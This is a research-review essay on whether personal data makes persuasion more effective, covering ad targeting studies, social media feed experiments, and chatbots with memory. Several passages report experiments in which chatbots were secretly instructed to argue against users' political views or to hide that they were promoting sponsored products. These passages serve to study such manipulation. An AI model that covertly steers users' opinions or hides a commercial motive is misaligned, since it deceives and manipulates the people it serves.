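Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues came closer to measuring an ad's effect in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*. They estimated the cost of an *incremental customer*, meaning one the advertiser would not have gained without the ad. In a randomized experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, they estimated how effective campaigns were as usual, and how much less effective the same campaigns would be if Meta couldn't use off-site data to decide who saw them.

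The median cost per incremental customer was $38.16 with off-site data. Without that data, it would rise 31% to $49.93, assuming the median loss of effectiveness. An advertiser spending $1,000 would therefore gain about 26 extra customers with the data and 20 without it.

This is good evidence that personal data makes advertising more effective, and doesn't just direct ads to people who would have bought anyway. But the campaigns were the same in both cases, so the six additional customers come mostly from better choices about whom to show the ads to. The 31% also understates the value of all of Meta's data, because without off-site data Meta would still know which pages people liked and which ads they clicked on.

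Most advertisers can't measure these effects on their own. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analyzed 25 large experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser might not know whether a campaign had made a healthy profit or lost half the money spent on it.

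The effects of ads are hard to measure because most people buy nothing in a given week while a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend an average of $7 with a standard deviation of $70, the shop keeps half of sales as profit, and a campaign costs 10 cents per person. The campaign breaks even if it raises average spending by 20 cents. In an experiment where a million people see the ads and a million don't, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about plus or minus 19 cents, so the experiment can barely distinguish a campaign that breaks even from one that does nothing.

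Measuring the gain from personalization is harder still. If a personalized ad raised spending by 22 cents instead of 20, an experiment would need nearly 400 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wernerfelt and colleagues could learn more because they combined results from thousands of advertisers. Other researchers often measure clicks, which are more common than purchases but may not lead to them.

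### Inaccurate profiles

Having a lot of data about people doesn't guarantee an accurate user model. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested more than 90 audiences from 19 data brokers, companies that sell information about consumers. On average, using a broker's profiles instead of choosing people at random increased the share with a desired trait by between 0% and 77%, depending on the trait.

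Even a 77% improvement over random selection can leave a profile wrong most of the time. If 20% of internet users follow sports, about 35% of the targeted audience would. Neumann and colleagues concluded that such audiences often weren't worth their price.

This supports the weak-model explanation for persuaders who buy ready-made profiles. It is weaker evidence about platforms such as Meta, which can learn directly from purchases. If people with browsing histories like Dana's buy heat pumps, a platform can show Dana heat pump ads without knowing whether Dana follows sports.

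### Ads for introverts and extraverts

The best-known evidence that personal data can improve the message itself comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers inferred it from people's Likes. For example, people who liked the TV series "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

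In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer showed women ads designed for introverts or extraverts. The second advertised a crossword app with ads designed for people low or high in openness to experience. Calculated from the paper's data, these are the purchases or app installs per 100,000 people reached:

| Campaign and audience | Ad for low scorers | Ad for high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts (low extraversion) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
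| Beauty retailer, extraverts (high extraversion) | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 537 | 478 |

Matz and colleagues report that women were 1.54 times as likely to buy after seeing a matching beauty ad as after seeing a mismatched one. As with the swapped charity appeals, this comparison overstates the gain from personalization, which should be measured against showing everyone the best single ad. That was the ad for introverts, which averaged 13.6 purchases per 100,000 across the two audiences. Matched ads averaged 15.1, or 11% more.

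Even that 11% is uncertain. It depends entirely on extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the extraverted ad and 90 after seeing the introverted one. After adjusting for the number of people each ad reached, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

In the crossword campaign, matching did slightly worse than showing everyone the better ad would have. The ad for people low in openness got more installs from both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have averaged 746 installs per 100,000, compared with 717 for matching. The difference among people high in openness could be chance, but the campaign provides no evidence that an advertiser would gain by matching the ads. Matched ads still beat mismatched ones by 31%, because the ad for people high in openness did badly with people low in openness.

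The third campaign did compare a tailored ad with the company's usual one. People who played competitors of the advertised puzzle game were fairly introverted, so Matz and colleagues replaced "Ready? FIRE!" with a message about winding down after a hard day. Of the people reached, 0.37% installed the game after the new ad, compared with 0.32% after the usual one. The new ad may have been better for everyone, although the researchers say this doesn't fully explain the result.

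The changes in behavior were also tiny in absolute terms. Matching the beauty ads to personality instead of mismatching them produced about five more purchases per 100,000 women. But Matz and colleagues call their results conservative, because they used only one Like per person to infer personality. A full history of Likes would give a better estimate, though it wouldn't help in a campaign where one ad works best for everyone.

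### The platform chose who saw each ad

In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection that Facebook had not shown the ads to random members of each audience. Its delivery system is designed to show each ad to people likely to respond to it, so the introverted women who saw one beauty ad may have differed from those who saw the other.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this *divergent delivery* and show that it can even reverse a result. They imagine a landscaper who tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. With invented click rates:

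| | Beauty ad | Water-saving ad |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks among nature lovers | 5% | 4% |
| Clicks among everyone else | 2% | 1% |
| Nature lovers as a share of viewers | 20% | 80% |
| Total clicks | 2.6% | 3.4% |

The beauty ad works better on both kinds of people, but the water-saving ad appears to win because the platform shows it to more nature lovers. The landscaper sees only the combined results and might change all of the business's marketing because of them.

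Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their case is reasonable, partly because the result held after adjusting for age. To produce the advantage for matched ads, Facebook would also have had to find better customers for each beauty ad in its matching audience than in the other one, rather than just finding keener shoppers for every ad.

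That could still have happened if the first few introverts to buy after seeing the introverted ad had something else in common, and the system then showed the ad to more people like them. The sales data are also consistent with this explanation. Matching didn't increase clicks on the beauty ads, but 4.6% of clicks on matched ads led to a purchase, compared with 3.0% on mismatched ones. Either the matched ads made visitors more willing to buy, or Facebook had sent the shop different visitors.

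Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, later measured how common this problem is. They examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare versions of a campaign, and checked whether people who saw different versions had similar traits, including 72 measures that Meta uses to predict responses to ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Adjusting for age and gender is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

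Using identical settings for every version reduced the differences. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in tests with the strictest settings, but only 20 tests in two years of data qualified.

Meta also offers *lift tests*, which compare people who can see a campaign with a random group who can't. In 3,204 of these tests, only 0.16% of differences between the two groups exceeded the same threshold. A lift test can therefore show whether an ad works on the people Meta chooses for it. But if two ads have different lifts, that may still be because Meta chose different people for each.

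Researchers can avoid the problem by running surveys, where they control who sees which ad. In Matz and colleagues' 2024 experiments, people who saw an iPhone ad that ChatGPT had written for extraverts said they would pay $33 more for the phone for each additional standard deviation of extraversion, though none of them had to buy it.

### AI-written ads on Meta

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) tested AI-personalized ads on Facebook and Instagram users. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote ads for a travel article, each aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people over 55. Some ads used a style meant to suit the group, some added themes associated with it, and others emphasized the parts of the article most likely to interest it. The researchers compared these ads with a text written for everyone and a picture with no text.

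Personalization made no clear difference. Averaged across the four groups, about 21% of the people reached by the untailored ad liked, shared or otherwise engaged with it, compared with 21% to 23% for the tailored ads. The only significant effect was among older adults, who engaged less with the ad in a style meant for them (14%) than with the untailored text (19%).

With roughly 2,500 people seeing each type of ad, the test could easily have missed an improvement of one or two percentage points. The picture without text also got 21% engagement, so the wording may have had little influence on most people. The models are old, and they tailored each ad only to age or gender. El Fraihi and colleagues also warn that Meta's A/B tool doesn't separate an ad's appeal from Meta's choice of who sees it.

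The researchers then removed all targeting instructions to see whom Meta would show the ads to. When the ad had only a picture, its audience was 63% male. Adding text in a style meant for women lowered the male share to 54%, but text in a style meant for older adults lowered the share of older adults from 14% to 8%. So the tailored wording had a clearer effect on who saw the ads than on how people responded to them.

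In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults most often chose the untailored ad as the most appealing. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati et al., 2025) also found that AI can write good ads without personal data. People preferred AI-written ads to human-written ones 59% of the time when both used general appeals such as authority or scarcity. When both were tailored to personality, people preferred the AI and human ads about equally. These results came from two experiments that differed in other ways, so they don't show that tailoring made the AI's ads worse.

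### Finding buyers and changing minds

Most of the measured value of behavioral targeting comes from finding the right people rather than tailoring the message to them, though no study separates the two exactly. Off-site data helped Meta's advertisers win about 31% more customers per dollar with the same ads. Matching the message to personality added about 11% to the beauty retailer's sales, possibly by chance, and nothing to the crossword app's installs. Because these figures come from different products and data, they suggest that finding the right people adds more, but not how much more.

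Targeting can find people who wouldn't have bought without the ad. Wernerfelt and colleagues counted only such customers, so the ads did change what those people did. But an ad can do that without changing anyone's mind. Dana may already want a heat pump and not know that a local firm installs them. Personal data could help the firm find her and win a sale by telling her so, but the same data would be far less useful for persuading someone who thinks heat pumps are a waste of money.

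Advertising gives some support to the view that there is little to gain from personal data, but the tests of tailored messages used only one Facebook Like per person, or just age and gender. Meta has much richer user models and already uses them to match ads to people, so the ads in its A/B tests reach different kinds of people. The published tests don't show how many extra sales this matching produces, because they can't separate its effect from the quality of the ads. The largest gains from personalized advertising could come from this matching, which outside researchers haven't been able to measure.

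## Social media feeds as long-run personalization

Social media feeds have personalized what people see for much longer than chatbots have. A platform may have ten years of records of what a user read, liked and scrolled past. It can use them to reorder the posts in her feed every time she opens the app, and it uses some of the same records to target ads. If detailed user models make persuasion much more effective, feeds are an obvious place to look for the effect. But platforms built these models to keep people engaged, which is different from changing their minds.

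### How a feed chooses posts

Most large platforms use *engagement-optimized ranking*, which orders posts by how likely a person is to react to them. It works roughly like this:

1. The platform collects candidate posts from accounts Dana follows and from others she might like.
2. A model uses her past behavior to predict how likely she is to like each post, reply to it, share it or linger on it.
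3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight for that action and adds up the results.
4. Dana sees the highest-scoring posts first. The platform records what she does and uses the records to improve its predictions.

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that the ranking code X, formerly Twitter, released in January 2026 relies on a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, instead of hand-written rules. The new model uses a person's engagement history to predict 15 actions, including replying, watching a video and blocking the author (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*), so the user model is a record of behavior.

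Documentation that Twitter published in 2023 gives an idea of the weights. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research center at New York University, relays one reading of it, in which a like counted for half as much as a repost and a reply for 27 times as much. Here is how those weights would rank two posts for Dana, with invented probabilities:

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
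|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm explanation of the carbon tax rebate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Post insulting people who oppose the tax | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0.56 |

The insult easily ranks higher because Dana might reply to it. The ranking doesn't take her opinion of the tax into account, and the insult may well harden her opposition.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested what this kind of ranking favors by comparing the top ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 Twitter users with the ten latest posts from accounts those users followed. The ranked posts were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and users said they felt worse about that side after reading them. Users also didn't prefer the political posts selected by the ranking. A system can evidently predict replies well without predicting what people want to read, let alone which argument would change their minds.

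### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. This substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

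A second experiment kept the ranking but pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a person's politics. It ran for three months with 23,377 users and is reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). Like-minded sources supplied 36% of what the treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Uncivil posts fell from 3.2% to 2.8% of views, and time spent on Facebook didn't change significantly.

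None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. These included opinions on issues, views of the candidates and *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. That is 3 points on an agreement scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, so the effect could still be several times as large as the 0.43 points that personal data added in the UK chatbot experiments. But seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, or less than one point on that scale.

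Nyhan and colleagues also looked for groups that responded differently, such as strong partisans or people with little political knowledge. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This fits the view that there is little to gain from personalization, although, as with the 2016 campaign ads, similar group averages can hide differences between individuals.

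Participants also saw little political content. About 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook was political. Participants in the control group saw 267 posts on a typical day, so at that rate about 18 would have been political, and the treatment changed the source of only some of those.

### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning off a ranked feed might be the wrong test, because any accounts the ranking had led people to follow would still fill a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they tested both turning the ranked feed off and turning it on for users of X. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Around 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so for them the ranked feed was a change.

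The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |

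Switching the feed on has a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship, where the estimates are zero, while switching it off has no statistically significant effects. The combined effect on opinions would be about 3 points on an agreement scale with a standard deviation of 25, or a third of the effect of an average conversation in the UK experiments. Unlike the Meta results, these results are clear evidence that a feed can change opinions on issues.

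The researchers explain this by saying that people kept following accounts the ranking had shown them. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off didn't make people unfollow anyone. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram. Alternatively, people who had chosen a chronological feed may have been different to begin with. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for something like a desire for control.

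It is much less clear that the user model caused the change in opinions. X's ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents, which a platform could do without personal data. Opinions seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The ranking did use personal data when it showed each side more of its own activists, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the overall increase in conservative posts.

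The comparison also favors the ranked feed because its posts were more popular, which is a separate advantage from personalization. They had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The experiment didn't include a feed that showed everyone the same popular posts, which would be the equivalent of the best uniform message.

### Recommended videos

A similar concern about video platforms is that their recommendations lead people toward increasingly partisan material. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants.

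In the first three, people watched a starting video and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. For some people, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the lists were evenly split between the two sides. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberals' choices were 6 percentage points more liberal than with balanced lists, and conservatives' choices were 12 points more conservative. The lists also changed viewing time in two groups of moderates, adding 7.3 minutes in one and cutting 4.9 minutes in the other. Attitudes toward the policies mostly did not change, with two exceptions in one study of the minimum wage. In that study, slanted lists made conservatives 3 points more conservative on a 100-point scale and moderates who had started with a conservative video 5 points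 more conservative.

The experiments could reliably detect effects as small as about 2 to 4 points, so they could easily have missed one the size of the gain from personal data in the UK. Whether moderates were assigned a liberal or a conservative starting video had a detectable effect, two or three times that threshold, so the starting video mattered more for them than how the system chose the rest.

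Across four experiments, Liu and colleagues found no substantial effect of the kind that critics of YouTube had predicted. In the fourth, they assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos. These results are weak evidence about rich user models, because the recommendations depended only on which side the last video took, while YouTube can draw on years of viewing. Liu and colleagues also stress that they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small number of susceptible people.

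### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Other researchers have changed feeds to try to change how people feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

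Pushing the posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 0-to-100 scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06), while adding them made people 2.5 degrees colder. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer of these posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time on X didn't change significantly.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. It compared the platforms' own feeds with five alternatives, most of which researchers had designed to reduce polarization. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees and reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use rose by 0.32 minutes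 on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. The alternatives had no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

An index effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny, and chance could have produced one significant result among the ten main outcomes that Stray and colleagues tested. But all five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, and the change in degrees is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

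Neither experiment needed much of a user model. Piccardi and colleagues demoted the same kinds of posts for everyone, and the effect didn't differ significantly by party or by the other traits they checked. In the six-month experiment, a feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones for everyone reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. A feed that added news on topics matched to each person's interests reduced it by 0.044. The two feeds changed different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of matching, but it gives no sign that matching was essential.

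### Do small effects mean there is a ceiling?

Social media feeds seem to be good evidence that there is little to gain from personal data. The platforms have years of data on each person and thousands of posts to choose from, yet large changes to their feeds usually move attitudes by a few points or not at all. Every experiment changed what people saw, and several changed how much time they spent on the platform. Hostility changed when researchers targeted it. Opinions on issues changed clearly only when Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's ranking.

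The most serious objection is that the platforms weren't trying to change attitudes. If one post would make Dana reconsider the carbon tax and another would make her write an angry reply, a ranking based on engagement will place the second higher. Stray and colleagues did try to change attitudes, as did Piccardi and colleagues, but both relied on general theories about which posts reduce hostility instead of training a system on records of which posts had changed which people. So these experiments don't show what a feed could do if it used ten years of Dana's behavior to persuade her.

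The experiments may also have been too short. Three months of seeing less like-minded content may not undo the effect of many years on Facebook, and the X results show that an effect can outlast the ranking that caused it. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure such cumulative effects. Their treatment didn't appear to work differently on people who had joined Facebook more recently, which is weak evidence against this explanation, but few Americans were new to Facebook by 2020. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* adds that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues, so a seven-week experiment could miss a change in partisanship.

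An experiment also changes only one person's feed. Dana's friends, her newspaper and the politicians she follows carry on as before. If a platform changed everyone's feed, her friends might share different things and politicians might write different posts to win attention, so Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger. They also expect larger effects if feeds changed on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, because their browser extension couldn't alter those. These are good reasons to think that feeds matter more than the experiments suggest, but not that personal data does, because a change that was identical for everyone would spread through friends and politicians in the same way.

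The feed experiments are therefore weaker evidence that there is little to gain from personal data than the amount of data behind them suggests. They mostly measure the effect of seeing different posts, without isolating what personal data adds.

### Could a feed profit from changing its users?

A feed might change people's preferences even if nobody wants it to. Suppose Dana spends 10 minutes a day on a feed full of gardening. If the platform shows her political arguments instead, she is bored at first and spends only 5 minutes a day, but after 20 days she is hooked and spends 20. Over 100 days, the two feeds compare like this:

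| Feed | First 20 days | Next 80 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 200 minutes | 800 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Political arguments | 100 minutes | 1,600 minutes | 1,700 minutes |

A system rewarded for today's engagement would show Dana gardening posts, but one rewarded for engagement over 100 days would do better by turning her into someone who argues about politics. It could learn this without a concept of preferences, given enough data to find that people who see certain posts now spend more time on the platform later. A more accurate user model would make the strategy more effective by identifying who is likely to get hooked and on what.

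All 15 predictions in X's published code are short-sighted in this sense, because they concern how someone will react to the post in front of them. But one of those reactions is following the author, which changes what the person sees from then on. Platforms also choose between ranking systems by testing which one keeps more users, as Milli and colleagues note. A ranking that happened to change people's tastes over several months in ways that made them use the platform more could win such a test, even though none of its predictions extended that far ahead.

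To show that this happens on a real platform, researchers would have to establish that a feed changes what people want, and that the system favors certain posts because this change leads to later engagement. The X experiment provides some evidence of the first. People followed new accounts after seeing the ranked feed, and those choices would have altered their chronological feeds as well. But the experiment provides no evidence that the system favored posts for this reason, because a system that optimized only for immediate likes could have had the same effect by accident.

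*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a mathematical model and simulations with laboratory experiments on hundreds of people, in which the rankings changed as participants reacted to them. Rewarding engagement and personalizing the rankings made extremism worse. This feedback loop between a ranking and its users doesn't require a system that gives up engagement now to get more later.

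Evidence from YouTube counts against one popular version of the worry, that the system has learned to lead people step by step toward extremes. Liu and colleagues analyzed the transcripts of real recommended videos and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. They also cite a study in which Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used automated accounts to follow chains of recommendations and found only a slight increase in extremity. But a platform could profit from changing people's tastes without making anyone more extreme. If Dana switched from gardening videos to celebrity gossip and watched twice as many videos, a measure of political extremity would not detect the change.

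## Chatbots that know their users over days and weeks

An everyday assistant could argue with a user while drawing on months of information about them. Social media feeds use years of records about people but don't argue with them. The chatbots in most persuasion experiments do argue, but with little information about the person. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, for example, lasted nine minutes on average. If Dana has asked the same chatbot about her boiler, her job and her mother's health for months, it may have enough information to choose a case for a carbon tax that suits her, and she may be more inclined to believe what it tells her.

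A chatbot could also become more persuasive over days or weeks of use without a better user model, because the user trusts it more or hears its argument more often. To measure what the user model adds, researchers have to compare the chatbot with one that people have used just as much but that remembers nothing about them.

### An assistant that argued against its users

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform with web search and voice mode, and recruited registered voters, mostly from California and Florida. For four weeks, participants used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

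The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The assistant was told to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when a subject such as jobs or taxes offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction, but during the closing survey one of them had a single conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view.

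| Treatment | Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion, people it reached | 0.068 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

On a 0 to 100 scale, the covert campaign moved people by about 1 point and the open conversation by about 12. The 12-point shift is a little above the average for conversations in the UK studies, so these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. Velez and colleagues also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. By that measure, the covert campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

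### How rarely the subject came up

People in the covert group averaged 65 conversations over the eight weeks, partly because the researchers paid them to have at least ten a week. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of those conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The assistant had argued its assigned side to only 44% of the group by then.

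The researchers chose basic income because it touches on many everyday subjects. Money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform and economic problems 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for a week in late September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone with ten conversations a week would bring up an election about once every 20 weeks.

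The chatbot missed some chances to make its argument, but this explains only part of why open persuasion had ten times the effect of covert persuasion. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 on the people the campaign reached, assuming that the instruction had no effect on anyone else. That is twice the overall effect but still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

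The arguments were also brief and scattered. The sentences mentioning basic income had a median total of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People who received the intended argument received it in an average of 2.7 conversations, so they may have read about 150 words on the subject in two months. Some of the effect had probably faded by the time of the survey. Among participants who'd had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. But the researchers added this comparison after the fact, and people who discuss the economy the day before a survey may differ from the rest.

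A weak model is an unlikely explanation. The platform ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in a separate experiment both moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation. Conversations on the platform also changed opinions. During the familiarization period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either praised its effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version made opinions 0.17 standard deviations more favorable, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

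### The cost of being noticed

Participants noticed even this restrained campaign. Compared with people whose assistant had no hidden instruction, the covert group rated their assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher for bias. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend the platform and to keep using it.

These differences are small, and the covert group trusted and used the platform about as much as everyone else. But the payments gave people a reason to keep chatting, so we can't tell from their message counts whether customers would have left. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would need to raise politics more often or push harder to have much effect, and that more users would then notice.

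Trying to hide persuasion can make it weaker. In the shopping experiments from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it freely. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share fell to 41%.

### What the eight weeks did not vary

The experiment on basic income can't show what personal data adds, because no group's assistant had more of it than another's. All three groups used the same platform, and everyone who already used AI could bring a "handoff document" in which their previous chatbot described their preferences. The covert assistant used one fact about each participant, their existing view, but only to decide which side to argue. Its hidden instruction didn't include tailoring its arguments to the person.

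The researchers also didn't train the assistant to persuade, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues trained some of their models to do so. The open conversation took place with a different chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasive a familiar assistant would be if it argued openly. People who had trusted the platform beforehand moved further than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but chance could easily explain the difference.

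The result is therefore better evidence about delivery than about user models. It shows that an assistant that waits for natural openings gets few of them, and that a sentence or two in passing does little. A user model might help with the shortage of openings. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often basic income would come up. The third of people with the most predicted openings received the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest.

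People with more openings were no more persuaded, but this is weak evidence that repetition doesn't work. If every exposure had added the same amount, the third with the most openings would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the third with the fewest, too little for the experiment to detect.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) did vary what information a chatbot had about its users. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's received a profile based on a long intake survey about the person's life, values and personality, and the third's received neither.

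People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more useful and competent, but personal data made no detectable difference to any of these changes. People did notice the personalization, since both personalized groups rated their chatbot as knowing them much better. Familiarity alone seems to have produced the closeness. Researchers who compared a long-standing personal assistant with a new chatbot could easily credit the user model with an effect of repeated use.

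Personalization at first made people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations in both personalized groups after the first session. Over the following days, the group with survey profiles made up about half of the difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport.

That can't explain the group whose chatbot used memory, because that chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same instructions on how to personalize as the chatbot with survey profiles. As in the experiment with heart rates and pupil sizes, the instructions may have changed the chatbot's behavior regardless of the data, and the researchers acknowledge this.

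One result favors memory. At the end of the study, participants worked with the chatbot to think of unusual uses for a household object. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions than those whose chatbot had no personal data (P = 0.027), but no more of its impossible ones. This was one of many comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for that. Accepting a suggested use for an object is also very different from changing one's mind about a tax.

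Participants also became more comfortable with the idea of seeking advice from chatbots, but this increase was smaller in the personalized groups. None of these outcomes measures persuasion directly. Someone who asks for advice wants help with a decision, whereas the chatbots in political experiments argue for a position someone else chose.

### A month with and without memory

In a longer trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) randomly varied whether a chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their personal lives or about UK policy. For half of the participants, the model received summaries of earlier conversations, including the person's details, preferences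 and emotions, and the advice it had given.

When participants rated whether the AI seemed to remember them on a 0 to 100 scale, the average was 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It did shift their view of the chatbot slightly from tool towards friend, by 3 points out of 100.

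The chatbot's manner mattered more. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity to make the chatbot warmer or colder, and the warmer versions moved the friend rating by 14.5 points. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13 points more personalized. So Dana may feel that a chatbot knows her even when it knows nothing about her, and trust based on that feeling wouldn't require a user model.

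In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session they found them only 4 points more engaging. A persuasion experiment that lasts one session could therefore overestimate the long-run effect of a chatbot's style and underestimate the effect of its memory.

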